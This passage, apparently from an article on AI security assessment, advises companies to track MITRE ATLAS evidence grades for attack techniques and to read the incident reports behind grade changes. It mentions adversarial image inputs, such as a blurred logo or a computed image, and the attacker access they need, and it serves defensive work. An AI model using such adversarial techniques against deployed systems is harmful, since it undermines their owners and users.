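MITRE ATLAS's evidence grades can help with part of this work, and Cunningham and Dotter say MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. A company could save the grades of the techniques that apply to its product and compare them before each assessment. If a technique moves from "demonstrated" to "realized", the company should read about the incident behind the change.

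One label may cover both crude and sophisticated versions of an attack, such as a blurred logo and a computed image, so the grade alone isn't enough to set the scope. The incident report may show what access the attacker had, how they made the input and what they gained. The company may not need a new test if the attacker needed a stolen model and the company's model is closed and well protected. If the attacker used an open model that the company also uses, the company should test for that attack before the next scheduled assessment.
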